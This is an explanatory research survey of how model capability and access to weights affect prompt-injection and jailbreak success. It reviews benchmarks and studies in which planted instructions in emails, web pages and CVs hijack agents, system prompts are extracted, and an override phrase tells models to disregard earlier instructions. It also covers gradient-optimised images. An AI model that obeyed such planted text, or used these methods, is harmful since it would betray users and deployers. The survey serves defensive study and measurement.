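# How a model's capability and access to its weights change which prompt-injection attacks work

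## What are prompt injection and jailbreaking, and what does an attacker need?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are also used in agents, programs that let a model use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in the material a model takes in, so that the model follows them instead of, or besides, its legitimate instructions. In a jailbreak, someone, usually the user, words a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. Both attacks use the abilities that make the models useful, reading text and doing what it asks. Better models might therefore be easier to attack, or they might be better at noticing attacks. Which attacks work may also depend on whether the attacker can download the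 model or only send it messages.

### One stream for instructions and data

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds it and repeats. Anything the model works on has to be in that sequence. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues write the usual arrangement in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) as P = Combine(T, C, f(I)), where I is the user's request, f(I) is the instruction the application makes from it, C is the outside content the application has fetched, and T is a template with slots for f(I) and C. The model receives P as one piece of text.

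Suppose someone asks a model to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The application fetches the page and pastes it in beside the request. The page's owner has included a sentence asking any summariser to finish with the word "marmalade", and the model returns an accurate summary that ends with "marmalade". The owner didn't have to break into anything, because the request and the owner's sentence were both plain English instructions in the same text, and the model acted on both. The same mechanism becomes dangerous when the model can send email or move money.

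In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this missing separation. They compare the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous because programmers can prevent SQL injection. They can mark part of a query as data, and the database engine will never execute that part. There is no way to set such a rule in a language model, which only predicts the next token. David C thinks developers may never fully fix the flaw, and advises them to limit what a hijacked model could do.

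Developers divide a chat model's input with role tags, which label text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each role a different level of authority. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured models' internal activations and found that their representation of who is speaking depends more on how the text sounds than on its tag. The separation between roles is therefore a learned tendency, which may be strong in one model and weak in another.

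### Who attacks and who is harmed

People confuse the two terms often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". The clearest way to distinguish them is by who the attacker is and who is harmed.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and the target is whoever deployed the model. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to ignore or reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who doesn't use the application but writes something it will later process, and the victim is usually the user. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening model to approve it. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the restrictions on what the model may produce,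 and it mostly harms outsiders, such as people who receive phishing emails the model wrote.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Prompt injection and jailbreaking partly overlap. Vassilev and colleagues class a jailbreak as one kind of attack by the user, but they also describe indirect injections that contain a jailbreak.

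An injected instruction need not ask for anything objectionable. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a marketing email tells the user's assistant to mark another email as read, and the user misses the contract deadline which that email announces. Any assistant should mark an email as read if its user asks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little against this attack, because the request is harmless and the only problem is that it didn't come from the user. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to defeat the refusal training itself, so a model may resist one kind of attack well and the other poorly.

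### Access to the model

An indirect attacker needs control of something the model will read, while a jailbreaker needs only an account. What else an attacker can do depends on how much access they have to the model itself.

An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient shows how a slight change to each number in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output, so the attacker can calculate how to improve an attack step by step instead of guessing at wordings. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, as full knowledge that includes the training data, and would call an attacker who has only the weights "gray-box". In practice, though, they also describe open-weight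 models, whose weights are public, as giving ready white-box access. These models are also useful to an attacker targeting a closed model, since an attack built on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer.

Gradients are awkward to use on text because a word can't be changed slightly. They are much better suited to images, which many current models accept, because pixels can change by tiny amounts.

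A language model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a vision-language model (VLM) converts a picture into vectors of the same kind. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and very simple VLM. Its image encoder g, a network already trained on pictures, converts the image X into a grid of feature vectors, Z = g(X). A trained matrix W then converts these into vectors H = W·Z of the same length as word embeddings, and the language model reads them in sequence with the text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts in a much stronger model, with a small two-layer network in place of the matrix. That network merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and the model also feeds features from inside the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. In the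 preceding generation, Qwen 2.5 VL, image vectors enter the context just as any other token's embedding does (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The later Qwen3.5 also inserts visual tokens into the language-token stream (*Ovis-Embedding*, 2026).

So an image gives an attacker another way into the model's single input stream. The attacker can write a readable instruction on the image without any access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can also compute the gradient back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, and use it to adjust them.

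### Three conditions for success

For an injected instruction to work, the model has to read it, obey it and manage to carry it out:

P(success) = P(reads the instruction) × P(obeys it, given that it reads it) × P(carries it out, given that it obeys)

This factorisation follows from the definition of conditional probability if "success" means that all three things happen, so it is not an empirical result. "Reads" covers finding the sentence in a long document, making out small print in an image or understanding an unusual language. "Carries out" covers everything between trying and finishing, which for an agent may take a dozen correct tool calls. For a jailbreak, the last factor is whether the forbidden answer is any good. The scheme fits less well when an attacker has used gradients to optimise an image, because the image may contain nothing that a person would recognise as an instruction.

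The numbers below are invented, to show how the factors can pull against one another.

| Invented case | Reads | Obeys, if it reads | Carries out, if it obeys | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Strong model, no special training | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Strong model trained to resist | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The weak model obeys nearly every instruction it notices, but the attack still mostly fails because the model misses the instruction or bungles the task. The strong model obeys less readily, yet the attack succeeds more than six times as often, because capability raises the product of the first and third factors (noticing the instruction and completing the task) almost tenfold. Training against injection then divides the middle factor, obedience, by thirty, which more than offsets that increase. A researcher who compared only the first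 two rows would conclude that capability makes models more vulnerable, while one who compared only the first and third would conclude the opposite.

The 8% and the 2% would also look fairly similar in a table of results, though the weak model is safe only because it is incompetent and would lose that protection as it improved. Ordinary tests measure the product of the factors but not each factor. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows some of what such tests miss. When a model translates product reviews and one review contains a planted command, the model can execute the command, translate it like any other sentence, or leave it out. A standard test scores the last two the same. The researchers took 574 injections that had hijacked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and added published defences to the model. With SecAlign,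 the model processed 54% of the planted commands as data and dropped 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it processed 27% as data and dropped 60%. Both defences blocked about 99% of attacks across the whole benchmark. If the model translated a command, it certainly read it and did not obey it, but if it dropped the command, either of the first two conditions could have failed.

Capability has no single scale either, and four measures recur in the research:

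- Chatbot Arena Elo: visitors to a public site vote between two models' answers, and a chess-style rating turns the votes into a score.
- AlpacaEval: a language model acting as judge compares a model's answers to a fixed set of instructions with those of a reference model, and the score is how often it prefers them.
- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions, with up to ten options each, across academic and professional subjects.
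- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to defeat non-specialists with a search engine.

The first two are closer to measuring how well a model does what people ask, and the last two are closer to measuring knowledge and reasoning. A study's correlation between "capability" and vulnerability may therefore depend on which measure it uses.

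### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly all the evidence is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Studies define attempts and goals differently enough that two equally robust models may have an ASR of 40% in one paper and 10% in another.

An attacker can succeed just by trying many times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that had reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The study had used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but only a single response for the rival. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers to each plain request from Llama 2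 7B Chat, with no jailbreak, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a similar but not identical judge.

The same data can give different attack success rates, depending on which total the successes are divided by. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

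Test results also depend on whether the attacks can change. Yi and colleagues ran a fixed set of test prompts against every model, which makes the comparison fair but measures only resistance to those prompts. The 464 people in the contest were adaptive attackers, who revised their attacks based on how the target responded. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks got past defences that had reported an ASR of 0%. A low ASR on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence of security, particularly if the set is old enough for developers to have trained against it.

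Studies also define success differently. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. The bar was lower in Yi and colleagues' test, where the model only had to follow the planted instruction. In jailbreak tests, the problem is often that the requests aren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one widely used set and judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case.

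Comparing models only within one study, with the same attacks, tries and rules, removes most of these differences, but it does not remove errors by the judge, which is often another language model. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Both can vary with the style of the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

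## Do models that follow instructions better obey injected instructions more often?

The idea that better models are easier to hijack comes largely from studies in 2023 and 2024 that ran the same attacks on a range of models and compared the results with a capability score. Most found that attacks succeeded more often on more capable models. One found no such pattern, and its least resistant model had one of the best scores for following ordinary instructions. The models are now well out of date, but the studies disagreed mainly because their tests were designed differently, and the same design choices affect newer comparisons.

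### The first large comparison

Yi and colleagues tested 25 models on BIPIA, their benchmark of 86,250 test prompts. The models did everyday tasks, such as answering questions about an email or summarising a news article, with an instruction planted at the beginning, middle or end of the material. Some of the planted instructions promoted a product or spread misinformation, and others told the model to write its answer in a cipher or a rare language. In the one programming task, the planted instructions told the model to add malicious code. The researchers then compared the attack success rate against each model with that model's Chatbot Arena Elo rating.

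Across all tasks the correlation was r = 0.64, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.66 on the text tasks and −0.03 on the code task, which barely affects the overall figure because it supplies less than 9% of the prompts. GPT-4 had the highest Elo and the highest ASR, at 31% compared with an average of 12%.

Yi and colleagues suggest that the stronger models' better grasp of language made them better at following the planted instructions. They offer two reasons why code was an exception. Chatbot Arena Elo measures general ability, so it may be a poor guide to coding skill. GPT-4 also recognised some of the malicious code and refused to comply, particularly when the code would have damaged a system rather than spied on its user. Capability can therefore help a model both to complete the attacker's task and to recognise what is wrong with it.

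Some models were far from the trend. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest Elo but an ASR of only 8%, lower than the 9% of Dolly-V2-12B, which had the lowest Elo.

OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo have the two highest Elo ratings and the two highest ASRs, so they could be producing much of the correlation. Yi and colleagues did not report a correlation without them, but it can be calculated from their published table. Over the other 23 models, r falls from 0.64 to about 0.40 (p ≈ 0.06), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.70. The slope of the fitted line also falls, from about 4.5 percentage points of ASR per 100 Elo points to about 2.

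The trend may still be real. Leaving out the most capable models narrows the range of capability, which tends to weaken any correlation, and there is nothing wrong with the data for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. But the evidence depends heavily on these two models, which come from one company and were the only closed models in the test.

### Extracting hidden prompts

In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about direct prompt injection in which the user tries to make an application reveal its system prompt. They collected the system prompts of 197 custom versions of ChatGPT, gave them to seven models, and tried 42 attacks of 14 kinds and ten more that each combined two kinds. An attack succeeded if the reply contained more than 80% of the system prompt's words in the same order.

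They plotted ASR against AlpacaEval 2.0 scores and reported a linear correlation but gave no coefficient. Like Yi and colleagues, they suspect that models which follow instructions better also follow malicious ones better. The plot includes only seven models, though, and three of them are versions of GPT-3.5.

The ranking also depends on which attacks are counted. Averaged across the best attack of each of the 14 kinds, GPT-4 leaked its prompt 54% of the time, less often than Mixtral 8x7B (62%) or Llama 2 70B (70%). But on the combined attacks, GPT-4 was the most vulnerable of the seven models, at 66%. Wang and colleagues think the combined attacks are harder instructions to follow, which would explain why they worked best on the strongest model.

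### A good instruction follower that resisted badly

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, gave eight models a simpler test. Each model had to answer a user's question from a passage presented as a web search result. At the end of the passage, the researchers added a harmless second question, which the passage also answered. They used 1,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets.

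Let Acc be a model's accuracy on the user's question with no injection, Adv its accuracy on that question with the injection present, and Adv′ its accuracy on the injected question. The performance drop rate is

PDR = (Acc − Adv) / Acc

This is the share of the model's original accuracy that the injection destroys, so a lower figure is better. The instruction discrimination rate is

IDR = Adv / (Adv + Adv′)

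which compares correct answers to the user's question with correct answers to either question, so a higher figure is better. Suppose a model answers 80% of users' questions correctly without an injection. With one, it answers only 20% of them correctly, along with 60% of the injected questions. Its PDR is 75% and its IDR is 25%.

Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, won 90.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, more than several much larger models, but it resisted injection worst of the eight models tested. Llama 2 70B Chat had the highest listed AlpacaEval score, 92.7%, and also resisted poorly. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2 resisted best. Claude 2 scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval, less than one point above Zephyr-7B, and Li and colleagues listed no score for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Alpaca-7B scored just 26.5% and was also among the least robust, so higher scores did not consistently go with weaker resistance.

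Three annotators who read the answers to 100 of the questions found broadly the same ranking. They also noticed that Claude 2 and Zephyr often answered both questions, a response the two formulas do not describe well.

Li and colleagues think some models had learned to follow any instruction in the prompt, especially one near the end, without identifying its source. In line with this, the less robust models did worse the closer the injected question was to the end of the passage. Position affected the more robust models less, but they also did worst when the question came last.

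The next test added a phrase before the injected question that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This hurt the three most robust models much more than the weakest ones. The weakest models were already answering the injected question, so their robustness couldn't drop much further. The more robust models had been distinguishing the two questions, and they understood the phrase well enough for it to change which one they answered.

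### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the capability scores. An AlpacaEval prompt contains only one instruction, so a model never has to choose between two and could score very well by always following the latest instruction. The scores that Li and colleagues used also cluster at the top, with four of the seven between 89% and 93%. Those four include Claude 2, one of the most robust models, and Zephyr, the least robust. Chatbot Arena Elo spread the models in BIPIA much further apart, but Arena voters also don't test whether a model can tell a user's instruction from someone else's.

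The studies also differ in how they count a weak model's mistakes. Suppose that, in the test by Li and colleagues, a model picks the user's question with probability s and the injected one otherwise, then gives a correct answer to that question with probability c. Then Acc = c, Adv = cs and Adv′ = c(1 − s), so the formulas give PDR = 1 − s and IDR = s. Because c cancels out, both measures depend only on how often the model picks the user's question. This is a simplification, since a model may answer both questions or find one of them harder, but it shows why answering badly does little to make a model look robust in this test.

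An ordinary ASR has no such correction, so a model that obeys an injection but fails at the injected task looks safe. Five of the 15 types of text attack in BIPIA's test set require the model to produce ciphers, encodings, reversed text, emoji substitutions or rare-language translations. A weak model that tried to write in a cipher but produced nonsense could easily count as having resisted the attack.

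Defensive prompts also affect the results. Li and colleagues gave every model a system prompt telling it to ignore instructions in the search results, and put tags around those results. The main comparison in BIPIA had no such defence, and neither did the first round of tests in *Raccoon*. When *Raccoon* added defensive prompts, the success rate of the most effective attack on GPT-4 fell from 99% to 3%, but it fell only from 95% to 90% on Llama 2 70B and from 94% to 92% on Mixtral. GPT-4 went from the most vulnerable of the seven models on this measure to by far the least vulnerable. A defensive prompt is itself an instruction, so it makes sense that a model that follows instructions well would benefit most.

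Versions of GPT-3.5 showed a similar contrast. Defensive prompts cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 84% to 26% on the November 2023 version, but the rate stayed near 60% on the versions before and after it. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had given the November models stronger safety training. GPT-3.5-Turbo was among the most robust models in Li and colleagues' study but the second most vulnerable in BIPIA, possibly because Li and colleagues tested the November version with a defensive prompt.

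However, defensive prompts did not always reverse the ranking. Yi and colleagues tried a defence that combined a reminder to ignore planted instructions with examples of correct behaviour. It cut GPT-4's attack success rate on the code task from 29% to 0.6%, compared with 6% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Across all tasks, GPT-4's rate with the defence was still 24%, compared with 9% for Vicuna-7B. The defence helped GPT-4 most when the outside material was short, as with emails and code. The researchers suggest that in such cases stronger models are better at applying a reminder and separating the user's request from the material.

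The ranking of models can also depend on what the attacker asks for. Refusal training did not help models resist the harmless questions in Li and colleagues' test. BIPIA's code attacks were malicious, and GPT-4 recognised and refused some of them even though the code gave no explicit sign of malice. These refusals may have lowered its ASR. Harmless tasks therefore come closer to testing whether a model follows requests from the right source, because results on harmful tasks also depend on whether it refuses harmful requests.

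### Models too weak to carry out an attack

An incompetent model is more likely to look safe when it runs as an agent, because an attacker's task may take many steps and the model may fail at one of them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle email, payments, travel bookings and workplace chat in a simulated environment. Each of its 629 test cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's. A program then checks the environment and counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

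| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that achieved their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 8% |
| Command R+ | 25% | 1% |

The two columns correlate at about r = 0.73, calculated here from the published figures. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the pattern as a form of inverse scaling, but not a very surprising one, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they follow the injection. Command R+ completed only a quarter of its user's tasks, so its ASR of 1% is weak evidence about whether it would obey an attacker. Even GPT-4o failed at one attack that required it to book the most expensive hotel in Paris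 and email out the user's personal details. It often did one but never both.

But incompetence can't explain the whole table. Attacks succeeded four times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude 3 Opus, though the two models were almost equally good at the user's tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most capable model in the table and had an attack success rate of 34%. Yet NIST notes that the upgraded version from October 2024 was among the best at resisting hijacking on AgentDojo.

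In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects, with instructions planted in posts that an ordinary user could have written. They counted an agent as obeying if it turned aside from its user's task, and separately recorded whether it then achieved the attacker's goal. Injections diverted the agents in up to 86% of cases, but no agent achieved the attacker's goal in more than 17%. They call this "security by incompetence".

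In the closest comparison in *WASP*, the stronger reasoning model o1 obeyed injected instructions more often than GPT-4o mini and finished a larger share of the attacks it began. Both models ran in the same tool-calling setup, and OpenAI had trained both to give text from tools less authority than the user's request. Injections diverted GPT-4o mini in 54% of cases and o1 in 86%. GPT-4o mini never finished an attacker's task, while o1 did so in 17% of cases, or about one in five of the attacks it began. GPT-4o mini also completed only 30% of its user's tasks under attack, compared with 70% for o1, even though the researchers had chosen easy tasks.

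A low rate in *WASP* can also mean that the agent never read the injected instruction. One of the user's tasks is to leave a specified comment on a GitLab issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. The paper replaces this task with one in which the right comment depends on the description, so the agent has to read it.

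*ceLLMate* (2025) criticises the benchmark for using fixed attacks that rarely succeed from start to finish and have become too weak to test defences on newer models. Instead of injecting prompts, the paper's researchers ran scripts that carried out the attacker's 12 GitLab goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent would. The model's obedience and skill can't affect the result, so this is a sensible way to test a barrier outside the model, but it can't measure how well a model resists injection.

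AgentDojo has a control that can distinguish models that resist injections from models that can't complete the attacker's tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) says that the model also receives these tasks as ordinary requests from its user. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 10%, but one completes 20% of the attacker's tasks when its user asks for them and the other completes 90%. Dividing the ASR by these figures suggests that the first model obeys about half of the injections and the second about one in nine. This estimate is rough, because a task may be harder to complete when it interrupts another one.

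### From correlation to cause

None of the rankings of different models can show that better instruction following causes vulnerability. The models differ in developer, training data and safety training as well as capability, and any of these could affect both scores. Many of the open models in BIPIA are also fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA models, so its 25 models provide less evidence than 25 independently developed ones would, and the usual p-values overstate the strength of that evidence. BIPIA's figures for WizardLM-70B and WizardLM-13B differ by no more than 0.03 percentage points on any of the four text tasks. Shared training might explain this, though the match is so close that it could also be a mistake in the table.

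The choice of attack adds more uncertainty. Debenedetti and colleagues compared their ten models using a single wording that had worked well in early trials. When they tried four wordings on GPT-4o, the attack success rate ranged from 4% to 58%. If other models are most vulnerable to different wordings, a ranking based on one wording partly reflects how well that wording suits each model.

Comparisons within one model are better evidence about cause, because the researchers changed only the prompt. The defensive prompt that Wang and colleagues added to GPT-4 caused the drop from 99% to 3%, and the phrase that Li and colleagues added caused the extra damage to their most robust models. These results suggest that a strong instruction follower is very sensitive to instructions about which text to obey, whether they come from the developer or the attacker. This sensitivity could make it either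 safer or more vulnerable than a weak model.

Because of this sensitivity, training can strongly affect whether a model obeys injected instructions. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* reports that, in later tests of more capable agents, capability and robustness were weakly correlated at best, and model family predicted robustness far better. Comparing sizes within a family removes some of the differences between developers, and in BIPIA the attack success rate did rise with size among both the Vicuna and the Llama 2 chat models.

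## How does resistance change as one model family grows or reasons longer?

Even models from one family can differ in more than size, because a developer may train the small and large ones differently. The effect of reasoning length is easier to isolate, because researchers can vary how much a model reasons before it answers without changing its weights.

### Copying a sentence without obeying it

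The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 entries. One winner was a prompt-injection task with 1,000 examples. The prompt told the model to repeat or capitalise each sentence, warned it not to follow any instructions in the sentences, and showed several sentences handled correctly. The last sentence contained a command. In the published example, the command was to list the Seven Dwarves, and the right response was to copy the sentence.

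The organisers measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct continuation. A loss of 0 means certainty, and higher is worse. Loss was high for the smallest models, fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), and then rose in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues think that the smallest models couldn't do the copying, that somewhat larger ones picked up the pattern from the examples, and that the largest began to follow the command instead. They call this inverted-U scaling, since performance improves and then declines. The highest losses at large scale came from GPT-3 and Anthropic models that developers had trained further on human ratings of their answers, which fits the idea that learning to follow instructions was part of the problem.

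However, loss measures probability, so it can rise without a change in behaviour. A model that already preferred the wrong continuation would have a higher loss if it became more confident in that choice. In the published example, the scored continuation is also only the first word of the sentence, so the loss shows whether the model would start copying but not whether it would go on to name any dwarves.

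After the contest, Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on the other four, including prompt injection.

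| PaLM size | Loss with the contest's prompt | Loss with one worked example added |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 8B | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 62B | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 540B | 1.7 | 0.4 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 74% for the correct continuation, a loss of 2.2 to 11%, and a loss of 1.7 to 18%. The largest model therefore recovered a little, so calling the curve "inverse" was a judgement call. On a task about altering famous quotations, accuracy fell from 55% at 1B to 31% at 62B, then rose to 40% at 540B, and Wei and colleagues called that curve U-shaped. They also called the injection task's curve U-shaped when the prompt included a complete worked example, although the 540B model still did worse than the 1B model.

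Wei and colleagues' explanation is that these tasks contain an easier "distractor task", in this case following the most recent command. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large enough ones can ignore it and do the real task. On this account, resistance to injection should eventually return with scale. They call the idea speculative and did not test it, and a slight recovery at one model size is weak support. Most of the models in the contest were also trained only to predict text, so these curves are a poor guide to modern chat models.

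### Stray remarks in larger Qwen3 models

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight chat models, using a newer benchmark that the paper introduced, DistractionIF. It tests whether a model can work on a text without acting on instruction-like remarks that happen to be in it. Each item has one real instruction, such as to translate the text, turn it into JSON or extract names and dates. The text contains three distracting remarks, drawn from more than 40 kinds. A remark might ask for a particular format, a word limit or a different tone, and it appears as an editor's note, a leftover interface label or an aside in a forwarded email. A model asked to translate the text should translate these remarks along with the rest, without following them.

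Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts, a correct answer for each item and five yes-or-no criteria. One criterion tests whether the model did the task, three test whether it resisted the three remarks, and the last tests the format. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a model passed an item only if it met all five criteria. A model too weak to do the task therefore fails the item instead of appearing robust. The researchers checked all the criteria by hand and corrected about 2% of the items. They also audited 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each of several representative models and found few disagreements.

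They presented the same material in three ways: with the instruction and text in one message, with the text in an earlier message than the instruction, and with the instruction in the system prompt. When the models answered without first writing out reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6B model to 37.6% for the 235B model, and it fell in all three arrangements. But as well as being larger, the 235B model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the smallest models are dense and use all of them.

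Su and colleagues attribute the decline to over-interpretation. A small model tends to process the whole reference text, including any notes, as one block. A larger one distinguishes the main body from the surrounding comments and treats the comments as guidance on handling the body. That inference is often useful, since people leave notes about how they want a document handled, but it is always wrong in this benchmark.

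To look for this effect in the models' probabilities, the researchers compared how likely each model found a good answer and a distracted one. They used perplexity, which for an answer X of N tokens is

PPL(X) = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎))

where P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability of each token given everything before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The "robustness margin ratio" is then

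RMR = PPL(distracted answer) / PPL(good answer)

and a lower ratio means that the model finds the distracted answer less surprising relative to the good one. The good answers came from Gemini 3 Pro. The distracted ones came from the 235B model, on 131 items where it had met none of the criteria.

| Qwen3 model | Perplexity of good answers | Perplexity of distracted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
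| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

The ratios for the 1.7B, 4B and 14B models are calculated here from the published averages. Apart from a rise at 1.7B, the ratio falls steadily with size, as the pass rate does. But the choice of answers could produce some of this trend. The 14B and 32B models may write more like the 235B model than the 0.6B model does, in which case they would assign its answers higher probability regardless of content. The items are also ones the largest model failed, so they may be especially misleading for large models.

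Even a ratio of 1.30 strongly favours the good answer. If each answer were 100 tokens long, the good one would be 1.3¹⁰⁰ (more than a hundred billion) times as likely. The ratio doesn't directly measure how often a model will be distracted, because a model almost never writes either of these exact answers.

The decline is at least partly reversible. Su and colleagues trained the 8B model on 2,000 new items with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The score was the share of the five criteria that an answer met. All the training items put the instruction and text in one message, but the model improved in every arrangement:

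| Arrangement | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and text in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Text in an earlier message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The model's average pass rate rose from 59% to 69%, above the untrained 0.6B model's 66%. The largest gain, 15.5 percentage points, came with the system prompt. The model's score on IFEval, a test of ordinary instruction following, rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.0%, so it did not gain robustness by following instructions less well in general. The training and test items came from the same kind of generator, so the gain might be smaller on other material. The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, which suggests that it measures just part of what makes a model robust.

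DistractionIF is limited as evidence about prompt injection mainly because its distractors are not attacks. Nobody wrote them to take control of a model, and a model that obeys one usually just gets the format or style wrong. Some are requests that an assistant might reasonably follow, such as a note asking for a formal tone in a draft that the user wants polished. A model that follows such a note might still refuse when a web page tells it to forward the user's email. On this benchmark, larger Qwen3 models are worse at ignoring embedded remarks, which could make them easier to hijack, but the benchmark doesn't measure hijacking.

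### From recognising an instruction to acting on it

A model that follows a planted instruction may have failed to represent it internally as data, or may have represented it that way and followed it anyway. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model represents this difference separately from whether it acts on it, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B. They read and edited the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

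They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a command is to be carried out or processed as data. The same command appeared in both roles. For example, the user might ask the model to carry out a request to add two numbers, or to summarise a note containing that request. The researchers also varied whether the command was in quotation marks, and in the hardest test they reversed the relationship between quotation marks and role that the probe had seen in training. The probe still scored 0.924, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508. The activations therefore contain information about the command's role that these features don't explain.

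Next, the researchers tested whether changing this information would change what the model did. They averaged the activations for instructions and for data, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to length 1. Call this role direction d. They then paired requests that needed different tools, one for the weather and one for a calculation. If h is the activation at some layer during one request and h_D is the activation at the same layer during the other, the edited activation is

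h′ = h + d dᵀ(h_D − h)

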